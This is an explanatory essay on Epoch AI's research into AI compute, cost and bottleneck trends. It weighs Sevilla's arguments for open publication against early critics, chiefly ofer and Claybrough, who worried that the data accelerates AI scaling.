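# Epoch AI's case for publishing AI trend research openly, and its early critics

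## What Epoch AI measures and why publishing it became disputed

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization that measures how fast artificial intelligence is developing. Its staff collect figures on the computing power, data, chips and money that go into AI systems, test what the finished systems can do, and put most of the results online for anyone to use. Governments, banks, journalists and AI companies all use Epoch's trend data, meaning figures that track AI's inputs, costs and abilities over time. Epoch does not build frontier models, but some of the people most worried about advanced AI have argued that it should publish less, because a good public account of how AI improves might help somebody build more capable systems sooner.

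### How Epoch began

In 2020 Jaime Sevilla, who had studied mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid, started a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen and spent much of it stuck at home because of the pandemic. The journalist Will Henshall reports in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024) that Sevilla was surprised to find nobody systematically analyzing recent trends in machine learning. With Pablo Villalobos, a younger student from his old school, he began going through hundreds of academic papers in his spare time, noting how much computation and data had gone into each significant model. The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his PhD and put out a call for volunteers.

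In February 2022, the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covered 123 milestone systems, about three times as many as earlier collections. They released the data along with the charts. One of the earlier collections came from a leading lab, OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had plotted 15 systems for the company's blog in 2018. The volunteers' paper did well online, and at a retreat that April they decided to become an organization, choosing its name with the help of a Twitter poll.

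In June 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, granted Epoch $1.96 million under its program on potential risks from advanced AI (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*, 2022). The same month, in *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) said they aimed to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. They hoped to inform the decisions of grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Epoch therefore developed close ties to the safety community, the researchers, funders and forum writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, which partly explains why the dispute over publication started there.

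Epoch AI now describes itself more broadly. In *Making sense of AI*, it says it is neutral toward any specific agenda, lists both entrepreneurs and governments among those its research should serve, and commits to publishing everything by default.

### How an outsider estimates training compute

Much of Epoch's early work concerned training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication.

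People care about this number because of scaling, the practice of making models more capable by training them with more compute, data and parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The data, for a language model, is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The gains from scaling are regular enough to write down. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into it:

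L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. Adding parameters or tokens requires more compute, so a chart of training compute over the years is also a rough guide to where abilities are heading.

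To get from N and D to compute, count what the computer does with a single token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the error falls. Each layer of the network needs two calculations here, one for its own parameters and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts each of these at about the cost of the forward pass, which adds four more operations. The total is six per parameter per token:

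C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to test their predictions. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text.

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues say that Chinchilla had the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, and they give Gopher's as 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule's estimate for Chinchilla is within about 2 percent of that figure. Its estimate for Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) is about an eighth too low. Both estimates are close enough for a trend chart, and anyone with the paper and a calculator could have made them.

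When a lab does not publish N and D, an outsider can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak reached in practice, which is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to OpenAI's Image GPT, which the company said took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one V100 chip running for one day). At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30 percent utilization, that makes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When a company discloses even less, Epoch's staff can estimate a model's compute from how much other models needed to score as well on standard tests.

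Epoch grades each estimate by how certain it is. With 90 percent probability, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is graded speculative because Epoch had only secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Some of the models that people most want to know about therefore have the least certain estimates.

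### How fast compute grows

Researchers usually state this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute of ordinary-sized milestone models grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year between 2010 and 2022. Ten to the power 0.6 is about 4, so compute roughly quadrupled each year, doubling about every six months (the paper gives 5.7, from the unrounded slope). At that rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. Before 2010, it doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double their transistor density every two years.

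Training compute for the very largest models appeared to be growing more slowly at the time, by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. That estimate rested on only 16 systems, and the team warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Later data give the warning some support. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and about 10,000-fold over the whole period. The comparison is loose because the 2022 paper counted large models of every kind, not only language models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 850 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

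The error bands matter less when growth is this fast. At fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is a little over two years. A trend line fitted to hundreds of models can still be reliable with errors of that size, as long as they are not all in the same direction. But errors that large in a single entry can make it unclear whether that model has crossed a legal limit.

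### What Epoch publishes

The training-compute charts are now a small part of the output, which includes:

- A database of over 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950, the largest public one of its kind according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.
- Cost and hardware trends. Epoch AI has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar improving by 49 percent a year since 2023.
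- Work on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI counts among its outputs a breakdown of the innovations in DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model.
- Bottleneck studies, which ask what could stop scaling. Henshall describes one from November 2022, which warned that developers might soon run out of training data.
- Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, such as FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.
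- Trackers of data centers and chips. The data-center tracker dates from November 2025, and trackers of chip sales, owners, users and imports followed in 2026.

The trackers matter for the dispute because they go beyond the work of the 2021 volunteers, who mostly copied and combined numbers that developers had already published. For the data-center tracker, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes measuring cooling equipment on satellite images, because the cooling a site needs indicates how much power its chips draw, and then checking the result against building permits. Companies had left much of this information unclear. The announcement also names investors among the intended users, alongside the public, researchers and policymakers.

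### When true information can do harm

The critics use the term "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could do harm or help someone do harm. The definition is limited to true information because the harm from false information is a separate and more familiar problem.

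Some of Bostrom's cases involve dangerous detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A chart of training compute is far less dangerous than that, and less directly useful than a result like the one behind Chinchilla, which a lab could apply in its next training run. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same training compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Epoch's charts are closer to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, where pointing people toward a potent idea raises the risk even if the idea is already public. Anyone who read the scaling papers in 2022 could have worked out that compute was growing fast, but this was harder to miss after The Economist featured Epoch's data that year. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. He was cataloguing hazards and did not try to estimate how common or serious they are.

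Much then depends on whether the people who use a finding would soon have had it even if nobody had published it. If every reader would have had the same chart within a few months, publishing it did little harm, but also little good. Defending openness on this ground therefore requires that the labs already have the numbers and that officials and the public don't.

The size of that gap probably depends on the output. A lab knows its own training compute exactly, and it can use 6ND to estimate a rival's from a published paper as easily as Epoch can. It may know much less about the rival's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The ranges are wide (1.3 to 2.2 million for OpenAI), but a competitor might still learn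 something from them.

### Why measurement alone can worry people

People who fear advanced AI worry here about acceleration, meaning that someone will build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. A group that only measures AI trends could contribute to this because it cannot choose who acts on its charts. A regulator may use the compute trend to set a compute threshold, a legal rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed a given threshold. An investor may see the same trend as a reason to put money into chips; MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market note, includes Epoch's estimates of each country's share of AI computing power. A lab can use this kind of research to plan. Epoch AI calculated that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, and that frontier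 runs would reach that length around 2027. This gives officials a reason to expect that growth in compute may slow. But the analysis also describes how developers could respond, by building their clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them, which is close to planning advice.

On June 29, 2022, two days after the founders announced Epoch on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called ofer asked how they decided what to analyze and how to communicate it. The commenter wrote that such work could be extremely beneficial, but that getting many people "more hyped about scaling up ML models" could be counterproductive, and The Economist had run its article on Epoch's data under the title "The blessings of scale".

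## Epoch's three reasons for publishing openly

Sevilla answered ofer the same day in the thread under Epoch's launch post. He wished more people thought about how publications can do harm, especially in AI. But he felt that in the safety community "the pendulum has swung too far", and that the community would gain from discussing AI progress more openly. He was asking for somewhat more openness than was usual there. Epoch already had a review procedure that let any staff member object to a planned publication.

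Over the next three years, he and his colleagues gave three reasons for publishing. Governments need facts about AI to regulate it. People in general make better decisions when knowledge of AI is not confined to insiders. And the leading labs already have strong motives to scale and know much of what Epoch finds, so publishing does little to speed them up. These reasons rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

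### Facts for governments

In October 2024 the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, asked Sevilla what decisions anyone was making differently because of Epoch. Sevilla's main answer was policymaking. Governments had recently become interested in governing AI, and to do that they needed to understand what drives its development. He gave the example of compute, which matters a great deal to how capable a model is. Officials can count compute and restrict access to it, which they can't easily do with good ideas.

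Spelled out, the policy argument needs four premises:

- Governments will make rules for AI whether or not they have good figures.
- Some of those rules depend on quantities, such as the amount of training compute that should trigger a safety review.
- Officials would not get reliable figures in time from the companies or from their own staff.
- Officials who have the figures write better rules than officials who don't.

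President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan that he didn't know how the drafters had chosen that number. He had "a big suspicion" that they looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had reached, but that companies might try to reach within a year or so. The arithmetic fits. Earlier in 2023, Epoch's staff had put GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.3 times below the threshold. If compute grows fourfold a year, covering that distance takes

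log(3.3) / log(4) ≈ 0.87 years,

or a little over ten months. This doesn't prove that anyone in the White House used Epoch's charts. It does show why a drafter would want them, since without a growth rate there is no telling whether a threshold will start to apply next year or in ten years.

Growth also makes a fixed threshold go out of date. If the frontier quadruples every year, in three years it will be 64 times higher than a threshold set at today's frontier, and the rule may cover many developers it was never meant for. Sevilla uses a similar case in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) to explain what the organization will and won't do. Its staff might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that keeping the rule narrow means raising the threshold, but they would not officially recommend raising it.

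Epoch AI aimed to inform policy from the start. Its *2022 impact report* said the staff wanted to "enable better governance" by gathering information on the timing of new developments, studying which levers can influence AI progress and making past trends easier to understand. According to the *2023 Impact Report*, they had advised Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and had submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on language models. They had also reviewed the executive order's provisions on models trained on biological data, and their findings, though small, would be useful to a lawyer drafting the next version. One protein model was already over the threshold, and the order was ambiguous about models that developers had only fine-tuned on biological data or had trained on a mixture.

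Governments also use such facts for purposes other than regulation. One of Epoch's best-known studies examined whether power, chips, data or latency (the delays that build up when many steps must run one after another) would stop training compute from growing through 2030. It found that growth could quite likely continue, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* said the study was already helping governments plan the infrastructure that AI development needs, and counted this as a benefit. Epoch's argument doesn't promise that informed governments will slow AI down, even though someone might support informing them for that reason.

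Informing officials doesn't fully justify open publication, because Epoch could brief them in private, and on sensitive topics it sometimes does. Sevilla argues in *What is Epoch?* that public work reaches people Epoch AI "would not have thought of". Publishing figures also lets other people check them. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, said in a testimonial for Epoch AI that he had several times thought he had found errors in its results, only to go through its notebooks and discover that it had them right. A testimonial that an organization picks for its own report is weak evidence of accuracy, but Friedman could not have checked a confidential briefing, and a legislator defending a disputed threshold is better off with a figure that opponents can look up.

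### "Please report your compute"

Epoch can only work with what developers disclose or let slip. Its staff complained about this in *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They had looked at the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021. None stated its training compute unambiguously, for example as a FLOP count. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, encouraged authors to report compute but typically asked only for the hardware and the training setup.

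The staff found this gap strange, given how much training compute had changed. They estimated that the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, took 7 × 10^5 FLOP to train, and that GPT-4 took almost 20 orders of magnitude more.

Some of Epoch's reasons for reporting compute come from good scientific practice. A team that wants to repeat an experiment has to know what hardware and budget it needs. When a new model beats an old one, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from a better method rather than extra compute unless they know how much compute each model used. Reporting would also show which organizations could still afford to train competitive models, at a time when few could.

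Published compute data could also help with prediction. If researchers had enough pairs of compute and performance, they could map one onto the other, extend the compute trend, and guess which new abilities or dangers might come next. This would give safety researchers some warning. *Please Report Your Compute* said only that we "might be able to" do this. A year later Sevilla told Filan that what a 10^28 FLOP model would be able to do was "still this huge open question", so researchers evidently could not yet make such predictions.

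The regulatory point depends on much less. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and its risks are hard to assess even afterward, but its developer can work out the training compute in advance. That makes compute what the article calls "a legible lever". A regulator can require a special review above a certain amount of compute without first determining what the model can do.

This only works if everyone counts the same thing. The staff recommended reporting the total FLOP of the final training run. They admitted that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder. They did not accept training time and hardware as a substitute. They had found that some existing tools overcounted or undercounted, so they also asked the makers of standard machine learning software to build in automatic counters.

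Sevilla told Filan that the leading labs, by contrast, had been growing more reluctant to share details for a couple of years, which made him a bit sad. Epoch's staff had to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra in two ways, one based on guesses about the hardware and the other on benchmark scores. The estimates roughly agreed, at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five. He understood why the labs withheld compute figures, since they are "to some extent" useful to competitors.

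### Knowledge outside the labs

*What is Epoch?* also gives the broadest version of the case. Sevilla writes that by default, "a few individuals closely working in the technology" will have most of the information about AI, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers will get a limited and delayed view. Epoch tries to narrow that gap because it believes that if everyone knows more about AI, "we will make better decisions on average".

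Unlike the policy argument, this one doesn't depend on knowing in advance who will decide what. It applies to anyone outside the labs who has a decision to make and too little information. An electric utility, for instance, has to plan years ahead for the power that data centers will draw, and that planning has nothing to do with a compute threshold. Epoch worked on a report about this with the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry. According to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*, the report helps the institute and its partners plan for AI's effect on the grid.

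Sevilla limits his claim to what happens "on average." He adds that he won't agree with every decision that Epoch's work informs, so he accepts that some readers will put the data to bad use. He bets that the good uses outweigh the bad ones. Even if information helps people get what they want, some of them may want things that are bad for everyone else. So he is right only if people's aims are mostly decent, or if ignorance does more damage than well-informed selfishness. Either seems plausible, but Sevilla doesn't measure either one.

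Readers of the forum copy of *What is Epoch?* doubted the premise. One wrote that several staff members had just made "an incredibly bad decision" despite being far better informed than the average reader. The comment probably referred to the employees who had left to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for automating work. Another reader pointed out that people once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment. These anecdotes can't refute a claim about averages, but the Mechanize founders had the same charts as their colleagues and drew different conclusions about what to do. More charts would probably not have changed that.

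Sevilla's favorite comparison is with climate economics. He told Henshall that Epoch wanted to set "the basis for rigorous study and thoughtful action guided by evidence" for AI, as the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Henshall describes an AI debate that lacked this basis. In early 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI that can do any human task in the "reasonably close-ish future", while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought it would take a long time. Listeners had little to go on except which of the two they trusted.

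Nordhaus's DICE model links emissions, warming and economic damage in a set of equations, so two people who disagree about climate policy can find the assumption that divides them. Epoch's staff wanted an equivalent for AI, and the 2024 report described plans for a model that would combine growth theory with scaling laws and become a standard tool for governments and academics, as DICE had. They released it in 2025 as GATE. In the model, investment in AI hardware and research leads to more automation, automation raises output, and some of the extra output funds further investment. In some scenarios, society puts over a fifth of yearly output back into AI. The staff conceded in Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) that realistic predictions would take further work, including calibration against real data. Until that work is done, GATE can help people find the source of a disagreement but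 can't do much to resolve it.

Epoch's publications sometimes mainly show how little anyone knows. In the 2023 report, Epoch AI speculatively estimated the training compute needed for AI that could replace people in most economically useful tasks. After adjusting for better algorithms, the estimate ranged from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP, a hundred-trillion-fold difference. This range is too wide to predict when such AI will arrive, but the uncertainty is worth knowing about for anyone who has been listening to confident predictions.

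But the climate comparison has a weakness. An oil company can't use Nordhaus's equations to find oil, whereas an AI company might use a study of bottlenecks to get around them. When Filan asked whether Epoch's research might speed up AI, Sevilla agreed that to an extent it might, because understanding AI better "naturally helps people build better AI".

### What the labs already have

His defense is that the effect is small. In the 2022 thread under the post by Sevilla and colleagues, he wrote that talk of scaling was unlikely to lead major companies to invest much more, since "there are already huge incentives". Two years later he told Filan that a lot of Epoch's work was "already internally known within companies", and that he didn't imagine it was "massively critical" to what they were doing.

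Sevilla's remarks about incentives and internal knowledge answer separate worries, since a company could easily have the motive to spend on AI but lack the information. The remark about incentives answers the fear of hype. It assumes that labs decide how much to spend by looking at expected profits and at their rivals, and would do so without any public chart. The remark about internal knowledge answers the fear that Epoch hands over know-how, and it assumes that labs compile the same figures themselves. Sevilla gave no evidence for either claim at the time, and both are about companies that were already building AI, so they don't cover someone still deciding whether to invest in it.

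One exchange in the same interview counts against the claim about internal knowledge. Filan brought up the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that people who focus on forecasting can do about as well as intelligence analysts with access to classified material. Sevilla said that Epoch could, to some extent, be better than the AI companies at working out AI trends, because Epoch looks at the forest and "companies are just focused on the trees". If that is right, a lab could learn something from Epoch's overviews even if it knew every figure about its own models. The argument that the information would be available anyway is therefore a weaker defense for publishing the comparisons and syntheses that Epoch is proudest of.

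At best, this argument shows that publishing does little harm. The reason to publish has to be the benefit to people outside the labs, such as an official who sets a better threshold or a utility that builds the right power line, so the case for openness also needs the policy argument or the argument about public knowledge. The claim about the labs makes those two easier to defend, because the less publishing accelerates AI, the smaller the benefit needed to justify it, at least for someone who thinks acceleration is bad. Epoch takes no position on whether it is.

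Sevilla described the choice to Filan in much the same way. He said researchers can't control how others use their work, and Epoch's might speed up AI or make certain applications more likely. But he said it also leaves everyone better informed and better prepared. He found it "hard to say" how the risks and benefits balance out.

### From grantmakers to investors

The meaning of "everyone" has changed over the years. In the 2022 thread, Sevilla mostly meant the safety community. He wrote that its members would benefit from seeing "the current best guesses" of people who spend more time on these questions. That suited the grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers he and his co-founders had set up Epoch to serve.

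Epoch AI gradually began to describe industry as part of its audience. By the end of 2023, it called itself a relevant resource for "developers and researchers at the cutting edge" and pointed to mentions in Google's announcement of its Bard chatbot and on Nvidia's blog. A year later, it noted that the heads of Microsoft and Google had cited its data, and it spoke of serving "government, academia, and industry".

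In June 2025, Sevilla wrote that up-to-date data was crucial for decisions "in investments, governance and elsewhere", and listed investment firms among the companies Epoch AI works with. They include the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Sequoia commissioned research on how reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, improves with scale. Clients can pay a retainer for answers within 24 hours, and Epoch AI offers them "AI market forecasts" to guide business decisions.

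One of Epoch AI's published commitments shows the same change. *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, an earlier staff page, described the research as meant to be useful for "policymakers, scientists and institutions" working toward good outcomes from AI. Epoch AI now wants to serve anyone working toward those outcomes, "from governments to entrepreneurs".

Investors do not run Epoch AI. Its description of itself for journalists still names only "policymakers, researchers, and the public", and donors provide most of its money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Sevilla says that Epoch charges its clients at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidizing them by accident, and that the profits go mainly into public data and reports. AI has also become a much bigger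 business since 2022, and more people need to understand it, which probably explains part of the change.

The argument about public knowledge does apply to investors, since most of them are outside the labs and learn late what happens there. The policy argument gives no reason to serve them. Neither does the argument that the labs already know, because an investor who pays for a market forecast presumably didn't have it before. Most people outside the labs will also never see a private answer given within 24 hours, even if the fee helps pay for the charts they can see.

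## The early objection that trend data helps labs and investors scale

The earliest known written objection to Epoch's openness is a mild comment that ofer left in June 2022 under the launch post by Sevilla and colleagues. Ofer used the Economist article only to show why it mattered how Epoch chose and presented its analyses, and did not claim that the article was harmful on balance.

It was a fair example, though "The blessings of scale" was the title of a chart, not the article's headline. The chart appeared in The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022), a long briefing on large AI models, and plotted training compute since 1950 from the volunteers' data. It shows only how much compute was used to train the systems. The newspaper's staff added the judgment that more compute was a blessing. That supports ofer's point about communication, because a research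 group that publishes neutral figures cannot control the captions other people give them.

The rest of the briefing suggests that excitement about scaling didn't depend on Epoch. American venture capitalists had invested a record $115 billion in AI companies the year before. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia executives were already talking about models that would cost $1 billion to train. The Economist also quoted people who disliked the trend, including the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, who compared it to "building a supercar before we have invented the steering wheel".

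Another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often Epoch's staff had objected to a planned publication and what came of it. Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three times when staff dropped a project or cut information from an article because of considerations like "we may not want to call attention about this topic". So Epoch's founders already accepted that drawing attention to something true can do harm.

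### Few others wrote it down

Hardly anyone repeated ofer's warning in writing over the next two and a half years. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for Epoch AI, the launch post has 11 comments, including Sevilla's replies, and the 2022 impact report has one.

The November 2022 study of training data would have been an obvious target for this objection. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026 and the stock of low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They estimated about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The dates assumed no major innovations in data efficiency, but they called that assumption unrealistic and listed some likely innovations. Developers might get more out of each piece of text, train on text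 written by other models, or use automatic quality measures to pick out the good parts of poor sources. They guessed that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" here. Someone worried about acceleration could easily read that list as suggestions for what a lab should work on.

On LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety community writes, readers of *Will we run out of ML data?* argued about whether text written by language models would spoil the web as a source of training data. One commenter said this had already happened in machine translation, when people put Google's translations on their websites and data collectors gathered them as examples of good translation. Another reader asked how Google had screened them out, but the commenter held back the details because Google might not have published them. That was the closest anyone in the discussion came to worrying about disclosure, and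 it looks like ordinary discretion about a company's methods.

Epoch's work on algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have drawn a public objection before 2025 either. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated from over a hundred computer vision models that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Rates like these are more useful to forecasters than to engineers, because engineers can't use them to work out which improvement to make next.

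Research on post-training enhancements is closer to engineering. These are ways of getting more out of a model after the main training run, such as better prompts or access to tools. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, some of them give gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1 percent of the cost. This helps developers who can't afford a bigger run, but it could also be a problem for regulators who rely on a compute threshold, because a model under the threshold may perform like one well above it.

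People on LessWrong responded by asking for more such work. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a post on the same subject, called for experiments on how well the enhancements combine and how they affect dangerous abilities. A commenter there thought the Epoch paper should have mentioned that post-training is "particularly fertile ground" for AI systems that improve themselves. By ofer's standard, this comment, from someone enthusiastic about the topic, was probably as risky to publish as the paper.

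Epoch AI published the most detailed of the bottleneck studies, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, in 2024. The only substantive comment on its LessWrong copy, written about a year later, is a compliment from a researcher who had cited it.

In May 2024, *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) called for near-total silence, but it appealed to everyone working on AI and did not argue against trend data in particular. In an interview that October, Filan asked Sevilla whether Epoch's research would "tell people how to do a good job at making AI", and whether people should worry about that. He was raising the worry on behalf of his listeners, many of whom he said were concerned about existential risk. Nothing he said suggests that he wanted Epoch to publish less, and earlier in the interview he had recommended Epoch's trends dashboard to them and said he kept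 training-compute figures on his own flashcards.

The written record before 2025 consists of one commenter's warning about Epoch, one follow-up question and one interviewer's question, which is far too little to show what the safety community as a whole believed. Some people may have worried without commenting. Sevilla at first downvoted Stein-Perlman's questions, explaining that he wanted to discourage more conversation on the topic and that an organization might have to lie if asked about projects it had kept secret. He soon took the votes back and said he was overthinking it, but others may have had the same instinct. Sevilla also complained that the safety community had become too cautious, which suggests that he had met this caution in person.

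### Claybrough's charge

The fullest statement of the objection came in early 2025, when Jonathan Claybrough wrote on LessWrong that Epoch seemed to be doing a lot of work that would accelerate AI. He cited Epoch telling investors and policymakers that AI was "a huge economic deal", showing them "the bottlenecks you should work around", and building "capabilities benchmarks to optimize for".

Claybrough concluded that Epoch was raising the risk of catastrophe, assuming that nobody could yet align AGI, meaning make an AI with broadly human-level abilities reliably do what people want. He called this assumption common on LessWrong. A reader who thinks alignment is nearly solved, or that AGI is a long way off, could accept everything he wrote about acceleration and still not be alarmed.

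He also complained that Epoch's staff had talked at length in a recent podcast about AI replacing human workers within five to ten years without, as he heard it, even hinting at the risks. This puzzled him because Epoch's funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who both say they want to reduce those risks. One commenter replied that hardly anyone listens to such a specialized podcast without already knowing the arguments about AI risk. Another answered that listeners notice when well-informed people never mention a danger, and may conclude that the danger is small.

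Claybrough asked what he was missing and said the question was sincere. He suggested several innocent explanations, including that Epoch might expect governments to handle AI better if they knew early how important it was. He gave no example of a lab or investor acting because of Epoch's work. He described how the harm would come about but left open whether it had. Sevilla replied at length and granted that some of the work plausibly does speed up AI.

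### Four ways to speed up AI with a chart

Ofer and Claybrough had slightly different worries. Together with a third critic, they describe four ways Epoch's publications could speed up AI development, each of which depends on different facts being true.

Trend data could help labs scale by creating excitement that draws in money. This is all or most of ofer's worry, though ofer's comment doesn't say who would get excited or what they would do next. Sevilla connected hype to money in his reply about the companies' incentives. The full argument would be that a striking chart makes scaling look inevitable, so more people want to be part of it, and some of them bring money or talent.

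None of the critics estimated the size of the effect, but the growth rate gives a sense of what it would take. Suppose that excitement made labs use 10 percent more training compute than they otherwise would, and that compute still grew fourfold a year. Each new scale of model would then arrive earlier by

log(1.1) / log(4) ≈ 0.07 years,

or about 25 days. Now suppose that the excitement raised the growth rate itself by a tenth, from 4 to 4.4 times a year. A 10,000-fold increase would then take about 6.2 years, down from 6.6, which brings it forward by five months. A single burst of hype therefore matters little, while a lasting change in how fast people are willing to scale could matter a good deal. It is hard to believe that one organization's charts could raise the growth rate of the whole industry by a tenth. They might do it for a single company that was still making up its mind.

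Claybrough is the first critic known to have argued that trend data helps labs and investors scale, and the 2024 study shows why someone might think so. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030 and discussed what could raise each limit.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | What could raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Spreading the run over several regions |
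| Power, US network of sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | New power stations, planned three to five years ahead |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | More capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Text and other data generated by AI models |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | New network layouts, faster communication between chips, larger batches |

The study estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, and that power would probably be the first constraint to bind, followed by chips. An AI company that trusted this ranking would know to sign power contracts before it worried about latency, though its own engineers might have already worked that out. The power company that supplies it, or the bank that lends to that power company, may have had no such engineers and so could have learned more from the study.

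Trend data doesn't always encourage people to scale. The 2022 data study gave readers a reason to doubt that scaling could go on for long, which might have discouraged investors who took it seriously. But such a finding can also show engineers what to fix, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Claybrough also charged that Epoch AI's research reassures investors. This resembles the worry about hype, but it concerns people who do their sums before they spend. Before financing a data center, they want to know that the models it will serve won't stop improving two years after it opens. Epoch AI gave them some confidence by finding no technical barrier to another 10,000-fold increase in scale over GPT-4. Its staff also said that this increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that they had not thoroughly analyzed whether developers would choose to spend it. A cautious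 investor can still use the finding and do the missing analysis privately.

The researcher who later complimented Epoch on LessWrong noted that its finding about power came before the 2025 boom in AI-related energy stocks, and gave the study credit for this. A critic could cite the same sequence as a complaint, since investment in power supply helps remove the constraint that would have slowed AI down. But the order of events doesn't show that anyone bought shares because of the study. Data center builders had told their suppliers about their plans, and investors could have heard about the power shortage from them.

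A good benchmark can guide AI development even if nobody trains a model on its questions, because a difficult test with checkable answers lets a lab tell which changes to a model helped. In January 2025, a LessWrong user called 7vik made this point about FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Claybrough made it in more general terms shortly afterwards.

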